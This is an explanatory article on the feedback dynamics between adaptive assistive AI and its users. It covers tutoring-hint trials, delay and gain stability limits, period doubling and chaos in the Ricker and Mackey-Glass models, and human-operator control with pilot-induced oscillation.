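# Feedback loops between adaptive assistive AI and its user: stability, oscillation and chaos

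## How an adaptive assistant and its user form a closed loop

An adaptive assistant is a program or device that estimates something about its user, such as skill, workload or intention, and adjusts its help to fit the estimate. Examples include tutoring software, prosthetic hands that read muscle signals, and chatbots that pick up a user's writing style. The help changes the user, who learns while using the assistant, and the user's changed behavior supplies the data for the next estimate. Engineers call a system a closed loop when its output changes its next input. *Physical AI* (2026) recounts that Norbert Wiener introduced cybernetics in 1948 to study systems that act on the conditions they later measure.

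### One turn of the loop

Students at North Carolina State University practise proofs in propositional logic with a tutoring program called Deep Thought. A student starts from a few given statements and derives new ones, step by step, until they reach the conclusion. The program measures each step by timing it and scoring whether it leads towards a short proof, using the logged work of 796 earlier students as the standard.

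*Extending the Hint Factory for the assistance dilemma* (Maniktala, Isvik and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that predicts, at the start of each step, whether the student is about to need help. Needing help means taking a second quick but inefficient step in a row, or a step that is both slow and inefficient. If the classifier predicts need, the program displays a statement worth deriving next, and the student still has to find the rule and premises that yield it. Students derived the statement for 89% of these unrequested hints. Doing so improves the student's proof and perhaps their grasp of the method, and it adds an efficient step to the log. The next prediction is based on the updated log.

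This last link caused trouble. In tests on recorded data, the classifier caught about nine in ten of the steps where students needed help, and Maniktala and colleagues expected it to work in later semesters without retraining. Some students in those records had received hints at random moments, but none had received hints triggered by the classifier. In a live trial that 111 students completed, the classifier missed a need for help on 12.5% of steps among students who got its hints, compared with 5.6% among students who could only ask for hints. Maniktala and colleagues think this was probably because the hints always point to efficient steps, so students who used them looked like experts and the classifier predicted more expert steps to come.

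They also warn that the comparison is complex. A hint that works removes the evidence that the student needed it. On 1,008 steps, the classifier predicted that the student needed help, a hint appeared, and the student then made a good step. We can't tell from the log whether the student needed the hint. A fairer comparison uses only the steps where the classifier predicted that the student didn't need help. The published counts imply that about 17% of these steps went wrong in the group with automatic hints, compared with 10% in the other group. Even that gap could close if most of the hints that the second group requested on such steps prevented mistakes. The students with automatic hints still wrote shorter proofs on the final test and took 18 minutes to finish it, compared with 29 for the other group.

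Maniktala, Chi and Barnes (2022), in *Enhancing a Student Productivity Model for Adaptive Problem-Solving Assistance*, made two repairs. They gave only half credit for progress that a student made with a hint, so a step that raised the quality score from 81 to 87 counted as a rise to 84. They also retrained the classifier on students who had received the earlier automatic hints. On the same new students, the revised classifier missed a need for help on 7.1% of steps and the old one on 11.5%. But students also requested more hints that they probably did not need, on 5.5% of steps compared with 1.2% under the earlier policy. Maniktala and colleagues suspect growing reliance on hints, though the trial overlapped with the spring 2020 lockdown, which may have contributed.

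### The second learner

A fixed tool also forms a closed loop with its user. Someone steering with a joystick sees the cursor drift and corrects it. Only the user's rule of behaviour changes, though, and the user can rely on the tool to respond in the same way each time. *Biosignal-based co-adaptive user-machine interfaces for motor control* (Madduri, Burden and Orsborn, 2023) reviews what happens when the tool is a decoder, the algorithm that turns muscle or brain signals into commands for a device. When experimenters hold the decoder fixed, people gradually learn which signal to produce for the movement they want, forming an internal model that approaches the decoder's inverse. Once the decoder adapts as well, what the user and the decoder each learn depends on what the other has just learned. Madduri and colleagues call this co-adaptation and point out that nobody can program how the user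 adapts.

Recorded data is a weak test of an adaptive assistant because the user's behaviour in a recording stays the same whichever algorithm the engineer tries on it. In live use, as Madduri and colleagues note, feedback lets people change their behaviour, so a decoder's accuracy on recordings may not predict how well anyone controls the device. Testing on simulated users does not reliably solve this problem. *Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* (2026) cautions that tutoring policies learned in simulation depend heavily on the student model and may fail with real students. Recordings are still useful, since a classifier that fails on them is unlikely to succeed live, but a good score on them reflects how the user behaved before receiving the assistant's help.

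Gori, Nioche and colleagues (2026), in *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces*, model the two learners as players in a partially observable stochastic game. User and assistant share a task, and each observes only part of the joint state, which includes the other's internal state. In each round, the user observes, updates an internal state and acts, which changes the task; the assistant then does the same. If π_U and π_A are the policies by which user and assistant choose actions, and J_U(π_U, π_A) is the total reward the user can expect under them, then the best assistance is the π_A that maximizes J_U. A simpler and more common model treats the user as part of the assistant's surroundings and assumes that those surroundings always respond in the same way, apart from chance. A user who learns breaks that assumption. The assistant then has to adapt to what Gori and colleagues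 call "an ever-moving target", and the usual guarantees that its learning will converge no longer hold. It also becomes hard to tell how much the assistant contributed to a good result, since the user may have learned to work around bad help. Solving the full game is generally computationally intractable, so designers fix one party's policy or add other restrictions. Game theory studies which equilibrium, if any, two such learners reach.

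### Three speeds

"The loop" is really several loops, one inside another, and they differ in speed by factors of thousands.

Moment-to-moment control takes fractions of a second to seconds. A person tenses a muscle, the decoder moves the artificial hand, and the person sees the movement and corrects it. A chatbot can form a slower loop that repeats with each turn of conversation. *Navigating the Synchrony-Stability Frontier in Adaptive Chatbots* (2025) describes a design in which the program extracts a numerical profile of the user's style from each message, combines it with the style of its own previous reply, turns the result into instructions for the language model, and stores the style of the new reply for the next turn.

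Learning during use takes minutes to days and changes the rules themselves, as the decoder revises its parameters and the user acquires a skill. Madduri and colleagues cite decoders that update continually to keep up with drifts in neural recordings over minutes, while a person may need hours or days of practice to master a new interface.

Retraining a model on user logs takes weeks to months. Developers collect records, fit a new model and release it to people whose habits the old model helped form. The two Deep Thought trials were about four months apart, and the classifier in the second was trained on data from the first. On a larger scale, *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (2025) describes help policies trained on the logs of an online tutoring system.

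Carnegie Mellon University's *Adapting the Digital Tutor*, a profile of the computer scientist Vincent Aleven, divides adaptation in tutoring software into a step loop (help within a problem), a task loop (choice of the next problem) and a design loop (a new version of the software). The design loop is the same as the retraining loop. The step and task loops differ in what the tutor adjusts, and both can run within a single session.

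### Where the delay comes from

Delay is the time between a change in the user and when the assistant's response to it takes effect. Several sources add to this delay, and their contributions vary from loop to loop.

Sensing causes the first delay, because a program cannot time a step until the step ends. Averaging adds another. A single reading is noisy, so designers average several, and the average of the last *n* readings describes the user as he or she was about (*n* − 1)/2 readings ago. For a student who improves steadily, a ten-step average runs four and a half steps behind. Deep Thought's definition of need includes a similar short delay, because one quick inefficient step counts as a reasonable guess and only the next one counts as trouble. Computation adds delay too. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) names reasoning and tool use as sources of delay in a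 feedback loop, which matters for assistants that work for a while before they answer.

The user can also respond to help late. Deep Thought's logs contain 812 steps on which the classifier predicted need, a hint appeared, and the step still came out badly. In 613 of those cases, the student used the hint on the second step after it appeared. An assistant that judged its hints by the next step alone would have counted these as failures just before the students used them.

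In moment-to-moment control, the delay comes from sensing, averaging over a short window, computation and human reaction time. Learning during use adds averaging over many attempts and the slow growth of skill, habit or trust. In retraining, collecting logs accounts for most of the delay, and by the time the new version is released, those logs describe people who were using an earlier one.

### Five ways a loop can behave

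Suppose a certain amount of help suits a student. In each round, the deviation is the tutor's actual help minus that amount, so it is positive when the tutor helps too much and negative when it helps too little. Negative feedback opposes the deviation and positive feedback enlarges it; the terms don't imply blame or praise. Loop gain is the size of the correction that returns around the loop for each unit of deviation. The figures that follow are made up for illustration and don't describe a real tutor.

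With negative feedback and a gain of 0.5, each correction removes half of the deviation, so a deviation of 8 shrinks to 4, then 2, then 1. The user and assistant settle toward a fixed point, a joint state that does not change once reached. The fixed point is stable because small deviations from it shrink toward zero.

Raising the gain to 1.5 produces **damped oscillation**. The tutor now responds to a deviation of 8 with a correction of 12, so it overshoots, and the deviation goes from 8 to −4, 2, −1 and 0.5. The student gets too much help, then too little, by shrinking margins, and the loop settles at the same fixed point.

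At a gain of 3, the deviation grows with each swing, from 1 to −2 to 4. It cannot grow forever, since no tutor can give fewer than zero hints. If the deviation is limited to 5 in either direction, the series continues −5, 5, −5, 5. A series that starts from 3 instead of 1 settles into the same pattern. A self-sustaining oscillation that nearby states settle into is called a limit cycle.

All the feedback described so far is negative, yet the loop never settles. *Physical AI* warns against equating negative feedback with stability, and *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) adds that negative feedback can be unstable even in linear systems, where effects are proportional to causes. Delay worsens the problem because the correction responds to a deviation that has already changed. A worked model is needed to show how much gain a loop can tolerate at a given delay.

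In a runaway loop, each deviation comes back larger in the same direction. If it grows by half each time, a deviation of 1 becomes 1.5, then 2.25, then 3.4. More help means less practice, which means more need for help. Real loops of this kind eventually reach a limit, for instance when the tutor is writing the whole proof. If there is a limit at each end, the loop can be bistable, meaning that it has two stable fixed points and the starting state decides which one it reaches. Suppose a user does 52% of the work and the distance from 50% doubles each month. The user's monthly share goes from 52% to 54, 58, 66 and 82%, then stops at 100%, which is full independence. A user who starts at 48% goes to 46, 42, 34 and 18%, then stops at 0%, which is full dependence.

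**Chaos** is bounded, deterministic, non-repeating behaviour in which tiny differences in the starting state grow until prediction fails. For example, suppose a tutor helps on a share *h* of the steps in one round and a share 4*h*(1 − *h*) in the next. Starting from 0.300, the next eight shares are 0.840, 0.538, 0.994, 0.022, 0.088, 0.321, 0.872 and 0.448. Starting from 0.301, they are 0.842, 0.533, 0.996, 0.018, 0.069, 0.258, 0.765 and 0.719. The two series stay within 0.005 of each other for four rounds, but by the eighth they differ by 0.271.

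The Lyapunov exponent measures that growth as the average rate at which nearby trajectories separate. Under the chaotic rule, small gaps double each round on average, so the exponent is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. In the settling example, gaps halve each round, so the exponent is −0.69. The runaway example also has a positive exponent, about 0.41 until it reaches its limit, so a positive exponent indicates chaos only in a system that stays bounded.

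Chaos is easy to confuse with randomness. A random loop draws on chance in every round, so a second run from the same start gives a different history, whereas the rule above gives the same digits every time. A loop can also be unpredictable without being chaotic or random. A tutoring program may fail to predict what a student does because the phone rang or because the program doesn't measure tiredness, and the loop itself may still settle.

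The published counts for Deep Thought are totals over all the training problems, so they cannot show whether its hints oscillated or followed another of the five patterns. Oscillation was possible because hints made students look expert. The hints could then stop, and students could struggle again and bring the hints back.

### Stable does not mean good

A fixed point is only a state in which the loop stops changing, so reaching one isn't necessarily good. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* therefore sets aside the labels "positive" and "negative" and considers whether a loop converges to a *desirable* state. The user whose share of the work fell from 48% to zero, for example, has reached a very stable fixed point.

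In tutoring, help that improves immediate results does not always improve learning. *Data-Driven Hints in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Tithi, Fazeli and colleagues, 2026) reports that hints naming the exact next step lower mental load and raise completion rates, but often fail to teach strategies that carry over to other problems. They can also tempt students to click through hints without thinking. A tutor that tracked only completion would still record steady success. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* reports a related trade-off in its data between help policies that did best on short-term results, such as a correct second attempt at the same question, and those that did best on students' longer-term ability. A loop that adjusts its help based on second attempts could therefore settle at a level of help from which students learn less than they might.

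## A worked model of gain, delay and chaos in the loop

The smallest model that can show how much gain a loop tolerates has one user and one assistant, each represented by a single number. It is an illustration that has not been fitted to data from people, and its user does not learn, tire or lose patience. It is simple enough that a reader can check every result with a pocket calculator.

In round *t* the user carries a load x(t) and the assistant supplies an amount of help a(t):

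x(t) = d − b·a(t)

Here d is the load without help and b is the load that one unit of help removes. The assistant aims at a target load r, somewhere between boredom and overload. After each round it corrects the help in proportion to the miss:

a(t+1) = a(t) + η[x(t−τ) − r]

The learning rate η sets the size of each revision. The delay τ is measured in rounds, so with τ = 2 the assistant responds to the load from two rounds earlier. The assistant has nothing to correct at the fixed point a* = (d − r)/b. With d = 10, r = 7 and b = 1, the fixed point is three units of help, which bring the load to 7.

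Write e(t) for the deviation a(t) − a*. When help is e units too high, the load is b·e below the target, so the bracket in the update rule equals −b·e(t−τ) and the whole loop reduces to

e(t+1) = e(t) − k·e(t−τ), with k = ηb

The unassisted load and the target have dropped out, so only the delay and the loop gain k determine whether the loop settles. The designer chooses η, but b depends on the user. An assistant with η = 0.7 has a gain of 0.7 with a user for whom b = 1, and 1.05 with a user for whom the same help works 1.5 times as well (b = 1.5). If help adds to the load, as when a hint takes longer to read than the step takes to do, b is negative. The assistant then responds to overload with more help, which increases the overload, and the loop runs away.

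### How much gain a delay allows

With no delay the equation is e(t+1) = (1 − k)·e(t), and the deviation shrinks for any k between 0 and 2. For a longer delay, try a solution in which each deviation is z times the one before. It works if

z^(τ+1) − z^τ + k = 0

A complex solution z describes an oscillation. Each round, the oscillation's amplitude is multiplied by the magnitude of z, and its phase advances by the angle of z, ω, where 2π is a full cycle. The loop is stable when every solution has a magnitude below 1.

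At the limit, one pair of solutions has a length of exactly 1. Rewrite the equation as z^τ·(z − 1) = −k. A point on the unit circle at angle ω lies at a distance of 2·sin(ω/2) from 1, so k = 2·sin(ω/2). The directions have to match too. The direction of z − 1 is π/2 + ω/2, multiplying by z^τ adds τω, and the total must be π, the direction of −k. This gives ω = π/(2τ+1). Other angles also fit, but they need a larger k. The loop is therefore stable for

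0 < k < 2·sin(π/(2(2τ+1)))

Levin and May (1976) established this limit in *A note on difference-delay equations*. Matsunaga (1999), in *The asymptotic stability of x_{n+1}-x_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0*, writes it with a cosine, which gives the same number. He also proves that solutions on the unit circle always move outwards as the gain rises, so no higher gain restores stability.

At the limit, the oscillation has a period of 2π/ω = 4τ + 2 rounds. A quarter of that period is τ + ½ rounds, so by the time the assistant acts on a reading of too much help, the help has already fallen to the right level. The cut then pushes it below that level, which keeps the oscillation going.

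| Delay τ (rounds) | Gain at which stability ends | Period at that gain (rounds) | Highest gain without overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.618 | 10 | 0.148 |
| 5 | 0.285 | 22 | 0.067 |
| 10 | 0.149 | 42 | 0.035 |

The last column comes from the same equation. Up to a gain of τ^τ/(τ+1)^(τ+1), help that starts from a steady level returns to the fixed point without overshooting it. Most of the stable range lies above that value, so a delayed loop that settles will usually overshoot first.

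For any delay τ of a round or more, the loop is stable only if the gain times (τ + ½) stays below about π/2 (1.57). Doubling a long delay therefore roughly halves the largest gain at which the loop is stable. The same number appears in continuous time. In *Chaos in time delay systems, an educational review*, Wernecke, Sándor and Gros (2019) show that the fixed point of the simplest delayed equation, in which x changes at the rate −x(t−τ), is stable only while τ is below π/2.

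Averaging recent readings lowers the gain limit less than using a single old reading with a similar lag. If the update rule uses the average of the last n readings instead of one old reading, the same method gives a limit of 2n·sin²(π/(2n)), or 0.49 for ten readings. The ten-reading average lags by four and a half rounds, but the limit is only 0.35 for a single reading four rounds old and 0.28 for one five rounds old. The average has a higher limit because some of its readings are fresh.

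Many assistants adjust several things at once, and the corrections can interfere with one another. A tutor might set both the pace and the level of detail, with each change also affecting the quantity that the other controls. Matsunaga covers the case where this interference amounts to a rotation by an angle θ, so that part of each correction lands on the wrong quantity. The limit on the gain becomes 2·cos((τπ + |θ|)/(2τ+1)). With a delay of one round, a rotation of 30° lowers the limit from 1 to 0.68. At 90°, each correction lands entirely on the wrong quantity, and no gain is stable.

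### One round of delay at three gains

Suppose help has been one unit too high for two rounds, and the assistant has a one-round delay. The table gives the deviation e(t) for gains below, at and above the limit.

| Round | k = 0.8 | k = 1.0 | k = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 2 | −0.60 | −1 | −1.40 |
| 3 | −0.76 | −1 | −1.16 |
| 4 | −0.28 | 0 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 1 | 1.91 |
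| 6 | 0.55 | 1 | 1.29 |
| 7 | 0.29 | 0 | −1.01 |
| 8 | −0.15 | −1 | −2.55 |
| 9 | −0.38 | −1 | −1.34 |
| 10 | −0.26 | 0 | 1.72 |
| 11 | 0.04 | 1 | 3.33 |
| 12 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.27 |

For this delay, the length of z is √k at all three gains, so the swing shrinks by about 11% a round in the first column and grows by about 10% a round in the last. In the running example, the fixed point is 3 units of help, and by round 14 the third loop gives a negative amount of help.

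The middle column repeats every six rounds, but it isn't a limit cycle, because a loop that started twice as far from the fixed point would swing twice as widely for ever. The slightest change in gain would also replace this pattern with the behaviour in one of the neighbouring columns.

None of these loops can be chaotic. If the same loop runs from two slightly different starts, the gap between the two histories obeys the same equation as the deviation itself, because the equation only adds its terms and multiplies them by constants. If gaps grow, so do deviations. Kipnis and Komissarova (2006) prove in *Stability of a delay difference system* that, for linear loops in general, all histories decay to the fixed point when every z has a length below 1, and some histories grow without bound when any z has a length above 1. Chaos requires gaps to grow while behaviour stays bounded, so a linear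 loop with constant coefficients can't produce it.

### A multiplicative rule

Now change only the way in which the assistant revises its help. Remove the delay, and let each correction be a percentage of the current help instead of a fixed amount:

a(t+1) = a(t)·exp(η[x(t) − r])

This rule is a natural choice for a designer who wants to keep the amount of help from falling below zero. Learning algorithms with multiplicative updates are also common, and mathematicians have proved that some of them are chaotic.

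Let y be the help relative to its fixed point, so that y = 1 means 3 units in the running example. Since x − r = (d − r)(1 − y), the rule becomes

y(t+1) = y(t)·exp(R(1 − y(t))), with R = η(d − r)

Ecologists call this equation the Ricker map, after Bill Ricker, who introduced it to describe fish stocks. It is one of the two main examples in *Simple mathematical models with very complicated dynamics* (May, 1976), the biologist Robert May's review of how simple rules produce erratic behaviour.

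Close to the fixed point, each round of the new rule multiplies a small deviation by 1 − R, just as the additive rule without delay multiplies it by 1 − k, and stability ends at 2 in both cases. But the gain now depends on the excess of the unassisted load over the target instead of on the effect of help, b. An assistant with η = 0.5 is therefore stable on an easy topic where that excess is 3 (R = 1.5) but unstable on a harder topic where it is 6 (R = 3).

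The two rules behave differently far from the fixed point. The additive loop diverges beyond its stability limit. The multiplicative loop stays bounded for any R, because it cuts help that is much too high to almost nothing, and help can grow by at most a factor of exp(R) per round.

At R = 1.5, help that starts at 1.10 moves to 0.947, then 1.025, 0.987 and 1.006. May notes that local stability guarantees global stability for this map, so below R = 2 the loop settles from any positive starting value.

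At R = 2.3, the same starting value gives 0.87, 1.17, 0.79, 1.28, 0.68, 1.42, 0.54, 1.56, 0.43, 1.60, 0.41 and 1.59. The help then keeps alternating between 0.41 and 1.59, or 1.2 and 4.8 units. This is a true limit cycle, since other starting values lead to the same alternation.

### Period doubling

May explains why the two-step cycle appears by plotting the help two rounds ahead against the current help. At the fixed point, the one-round curve has slope 1 − R, and the two-round curve has the square of that slope, (1 − R)². As R rises past 2, the one-round slope falls below −1 and the two-round slope rises above 1. The two-round curve then crosses the line where help is unchanged after two rounds at two new points, and the loop alternates between them.

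The two-step cycle then loses stability in the same way. The slope that governs it starts at +1, falls as R rises, and reaches −1 at about R = 2.526, where a four-step cycle takes over. At R = 2.6 the help cycles through 1.905, 0.181, 1.523 and 0.391. Cycles of 8, 16 and 32 steps follow at ever smaller increases in R.

This sequence is called period doubling. Thunberg (2001) reports in *Periodicity versus Chaos in One-Dimensional Dynamics* that the distance between successive doublings shrinks by a factor that approaches 4.669 for any smooth rule with a single rounded hump. All the doublings therefore occur below a finite value of R, which May gives as 2.6924.

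Averages hide all of these cycles. The four values at R = 2.6 add up to 4, so the mean help is exactly 1 and the mean load is exactly on target. This happens because the logarithm of the help returns to its starting value over a complete cycle, so the corrections, which are proportional to 1 − y, must sum to zero. The same holds in the long run for any bounded history under either rule. An evaluation that reported only the average load would give a perfect score to an assistant that alternated between too much help and too little.

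### Chaos at R = 3

When R is above 2.6924, the map has cycles of infinitely many different lengths and histories that never repeat. The table shows two loops at R = 3 that start with levels of help 0.001 apart.

| Round | Start at 0.500 | Start at 0.501 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 2.241 | 2.239 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.054 | 0.0003 |
| 3 | 0.925 | 0.929 | 0.004 |
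| 4 | 1.159 | 1.149 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 0.720 | 0.735 | 0.015 |
| 6 | 1.669 | 1.628 | 0.041 |
| 7 | 0.224 | 0.247 | 0.023 |
| 8 | 2.299 | 2.366 | 0.067 |
| 9 | 0.047 | 0.039 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 0.816 | 0.702 | 0.114 |
| 11 | 1.418 | 1.716 | 0.298 |
| 12 | 0.404 | 0.200 | 0.204 |

The gap grows on average but not in every round. When help is far too high, the next correction cuts it to nearly zero in both loops, so the gap shrinks. In the following round, help rebounds in both loops and the gap widens about fourteenfold.

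The hump in the rule keeps the loops within bounds. Next round's help is greatest when present help is one third of the suitable amount and falls off on either side, so different amounts of help now can lead to the same amount next time. The rule stretches small differences in help and folds the results back into a limited range. In the long run, the help at R = 3 stays between 3% and 246% of the suitable amount. With the running example's numbers, the load then varies between 2.6 and 9.9 around its target of 7, even though the user does not change.

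A stronger correction can make the loop more regular. At R = 3.12 the amount of help repeats every three rounds, cycling through about 2.67, 0.015 and 0.32. May calculated that this periodic window starts at R = 3.1024 and ends, after a further cascade of doublings, at 3.1957. Another window, with a five-step cycle, opens at 2.9161 and closes less than 0.01 later. According to Thunberg, such windows are dense, which means one lies between any two values of R in the chaotic range, however close together. Yet the values that give true chaos take up a positive share of the range, so a randomly chosen R has a nonzero chance of producing it.

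This makes it hard to prove that any single value of R gives chaos. R = 3 lies in none of the windows that May lists, which cover basic cycles of up to six steps, but it could lie in a tiny window whose cycle is thousands of rounds long. Thunberg acknowledges that a finite run of observations can't distinguish such a cycle from chaos. He also warns that people often misread the theorem in Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke's paper "Period Three Implies Chaos". A three-step cycle does imply that some starts lead to irregular histories, but at R = 3.12 almost every start leads to the cycle itself, and nobody watching the loop would see anything irregular.

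### Chaos from delay alone

The multiplicative loop has no explicit delay, but the assistant corrects its help only once per round. If it revised its help continuously, at the rate η·a·(x − r), the help would follow the S-shaped curve of logistic growth and reach a steady level whatever the value of R. The loop loses stability at R = 3 because the assistant makes large corrections between readings.

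An explicit delay makes the loop less stable. If the multiplicative rule uses the load from τ rounds ago, it has the same stability limit near the fixed point as the additive rule, so one round of delay lowers the threshold from R = 2 to R = 1. May adds that when a difference equation includes more than one past value or more than one variable, chaos usually begins at milder nonlinearities.

In continuous time, delay can make even a single equation oscillate or become chaotic. Without delay, a single equation can't oscillate, and May notes that chaos seems to need at least three linked equations. These limits don't apply to a delayed equation because its present value doesn't determine its future. Continuing the solution requires all its values over the last τ units of time, so the state is a stretch of history and has infinitely many dimensions.

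The standard example is the Mackey-Glass equation, which Michael Mackey and Leon Glass devised to describe the production of blood cells:

x′(t) = 0.2·x(t−τ)/(1 + x(t−τ)^10) − 0.1·x(t)

Cells die at a constant rate of 0.1. The body makes new ones at a rate that depends on the count τ units of time ago, rising with that count when it is low and dropping steeply when it is high. The fixed point is x = 1 for any delay. If only the delay is lengthened, a linear analysis like the one above shows that the fixed point loses its stability at a delay of about 4.7, in a Hopf bifurcation, and the count begins to oscillate steadily. Wernecke and colleagues find period doubling as the delay grows further, with eight swings per period at τ = 16.40, and chaos from about τ = 16.48. At τ = 17.20 they measure a Lyapunov exponent of 0.0058, which means that a small gap between two trajectories doubles in about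 120 units of time, or about seven delays.

Just past the onset of chaos, the rough timing of the highs and lows can stay predictable for a long time, even though the exact value soon becomes unpredictable. At delays of 16.56 and 16.78, Wernecke and colleagues found that neighbouring histories separate exponentially across the width of a narrow band around the former cycle, but take far longer to drift apart along it.

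The form of the delay matters as much as its length. Replacing the single old reading in the Mackey-Glass equation with an average over the past whose weights fade exponentially reduces the system to two ordinary differential equations, which can't be chaotic. An assistant that keeps a fading average of its user's performance has this kind of memory. The result holds for smooth, continuous revision, so it doesn't rule out chaos when the assistant also makes large corrections at intervals.

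### Noise, limits on help and a changing user

Real readings contain errors, and a stable loop passes them on to the user. In the additive loop with a delay of one round and b = 1, a random error with a standard deviation of 1 in each load reading keeps the help fluctuating. The standard deviation of the help is 0.77 at a gain of 0.5, 1.6 at 0.8 and 3.5 at 0.95. Near the stability limit, each error starts a long series of swings that last about six rounds each, and the next error starts another series before the first dies out. On a chart this looks much like a limit cycle, although the loop is stable and would settle if the errors stopped.

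Thunberg reports that small random shocks often leave the overall distribution of a chaotic map roughly unchanged, even though a tiny permanent change in R can move the map into a periodic window and change the distribution completely. May considers the fine structure of these windows irrelevant for most practical purposes and prefers a statistical description. Erratic help from the AI could come from a deterministic rule, noisy readings or both, and telling these apart in a recording takes special tests.

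When limits on help contain a growing swing, a delay can complicate the resulting pattern. For example, suppose the additive loop with a delay of one round and a gain of 1.2 is limited to between 1 and 5 units of help. From the start used in the table above, it settles into a pattern that looks irregular at first glance but repeats exactly every 11 rounds, touching a limit in five of them.

A ceiling has an even stronger effect on the chaotic loop. Without a delay, next round's help depends only on this round's, so the same sequence follows each time the help reaches the ceiling. If it reaches the ceiling twice, it must keep repeating the steps in between. At R = 3, a ceiling of twice the suitable help produces a four-step cycle of 2, 0.10, 1.48 and 0.35. Lowering the ceiling to 1.5 makes the help alternate between 1.5 and 0.33. The loop is no longer chaotic but still oscillates, and the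 mean help is now 0.92, so the user carries more load than the designer intended.

Digital systems also sample the user's behavior at intervals and round the measurements. Wernecke and colleagues describe "micro-chaos" in some digital controllers, a very small, irregular jitter that can be lasting or temporary. When a person uses an assistant, larger sources of variation would probably hide it.

The user's own changes matter more. If b drifts upwards under the additive rule, or the material gets harder under the multiplicative one, the gain rises without the designer changing anything, and a loop that had settled for weeks can begin to swing. A cautious designer would keep the gain well below the limit, but the lower the gain, the more excess help an improving user gets. Suppose that practice lowers the unassisted load by 0.1 in every round. To keep up, the additive loop must cut its help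 at the same pace, and it cuts help only while the load is below target. The load therefore stays below target by 0.1/k, whatever the delay. This shortfall is 0.2 at a gain of 0.5. At a gain of 0.1, which is stable even with a delay of ten rounds, it is 1, so the learner always gets one unit more help than the target calls for.

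## Control theory for a human operator with delay

In the worked model, the assistant made every correction and the user carried the load. A person steering a machine from moment to moment also makes corrections, but after a reaction delay. Engineers began measuring this delay during the Second World War, when Arnold Tustin studied how gunners in England aimed power-driven guns. *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* (McRuer and Krendel, 1974) summarises the three decades of work that followed. The theory covers the fastest of the loops described earlier, so it applies to prosthetic hands, powered steering and shared flight controls, but not to a tutor's hints.

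### What a trained operator keeps constant

In the basic experiment, a screen shows only the error, which is the gap between a controlled point and its target. The target moves unpredictably, and the operator moves a stick to keep the error near zero. McRuer and Krendel compare recordings from machines that respond to the stick in different ways. The first row of recordings comes from a relatively untrained person and the others from one highly trained pilot.

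| What the stick sets | What the operator's stick movement follows | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The accumulated error | 0.18 s |
| Speed | The error | 0.14 s |
| Speed, after a lag of about a third of a second | The error plus its rate of change | 0.16 s |
| Acceleration | The error's rate of change | 0.43 s |
| Speed, in a machine that drifts off if left alone | The error | 0.07 s |

Operators change their control rule to suit the machine, but the operator and machine together behave in much the same way each time. If the stick sets speed, a steady push produces a growing displacement, so the machine accumulates the operator's commands and the operator only has to respond in proportion to the error. If the stick sets position, the machine accumulates nothing, and the operator has to do the accumulating. If the stick sets acceleration, the machine accumulates twice, and the operator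 cancels one accumulation by responding to how fast the error is changing, which requires anticipation and triples the operator's delay.

McRuer and Krendel call this regularity the crossover model. When the error is a wave of angular frequency ω, in radians per second, operator and machine together multiply it by

ω_c·e^(−jωτ)/(jω)

where j is the square root of −1. Dividing by jω represents the accumulation, which shrinks fast waves more than slow ones and delays every wave by a quarter of a cycle. The exponential adds the delay τ without changing the wave's size. The crossover frequency ω_c is the loop gain: an error of one unit brings a correction of ω_c units per second, τ seconds later. If the target stands still, the error therefore follows e′(t) = −ω_c·e(t−τ), the simplest delayed equation from the previous section with a gain added. *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*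 (2019) cautions that the model applies only to frequencies around ω_c, but those are the frequencies that decide whether this loop is stable.

### How much extra delay the loop tolerates

With a gain of 1, the simplest delayed equation is stable only for delays below π/2, as the previous section reported. The lag around the loop gives the limit for any gain. A wave that travels once around changes in size by a factor of ω_c/ω and falls behind by π/2 + ωτ. At ω = ω_c it returns at its original size, and a lag of π would make the correction add to the error, so stability requires

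π/2 + ω_c·τ < π, or ω_c·τ < π/2

The lag still available before the limit, π/2 − ω_c·τ, is the phase margin.

A user with ω_c = 3 rad/s and τ = 0.3 s has a product ω_cτ of 0.9, which leaves a phase margin of 0.67 radians, or about 38°. Suppose an assistant then filters the user's commands or computes its own corrections before the machine moves, and the user keeps responding as strongly as before. The last two columns come from solving the delayed equation.

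| Added latency | Total delay | Phase margin | Size of each swing relative to the last | Time per swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 s | 38° | 0.14 | 1.5 s |
| 0.10 s | 0.40 s | 21° | 0.44 | 1.7 s |
| 0.20 s | 0.50 s | 4° | 0.88 | 2.0 s |
| 0.25 s | 0.55 s | −5° | 1.15 | 2.2 s |

The loop becomes unstable when added latency exceeds 0.224 s. With a phase margin of 4° it is stable, but the oscillations after a single disturbance take about ten seconds to halve. With 0.25 s of added latency, they double in about the same time.

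### Three kinds of pilot-induced oscillation

Aviation engineers call such unwanted swings pilot-induced oscillations, although the aircraft's design is often at fault. The National Academies' *Varieties of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Experience* (1997) sorts them into three categories.

Category I oscillations are essentially linear, like those in the table. They come from too much lag or from an aircraft that is too sensitive or too sluggish, though excess sensitivity matters more than sluggishness. An assistant can add lag through filtering and computation, and sensitivity by amplifying the user's actions. Pilots can usually stop these oscillations by easing off, but not when the task demands tight control, as it does close to the ground.

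In Category II, part of the machine hits a limit on its speed or position. For example, the actuator, the motor that carries out commands, may have a top speed. It follows small commands exactly, but after a large one it is still moving one way when the user has already reversed the stick, so the lag grows with the size of the swing. An assistant that shares the actuator uses some of the available speed, which makes hitting the limit more likely. The National Academies point out that the crew of an aircraft with electronic controls may not feel that the actuators have reached their limit.

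In the worked example, a tester who tried only gentle movements would miss an instability in the loop with 0.1 s of added latency. Small swings die out quickly in that loop. But if the actuator has a top speed, once a swing carries it further from its centre than it can travel in 1.2 s, each swing is larger than the last. This threshold exists only if ω_c·τ is above 1, so the unassisted loop, at 0.9, doesn't have one.

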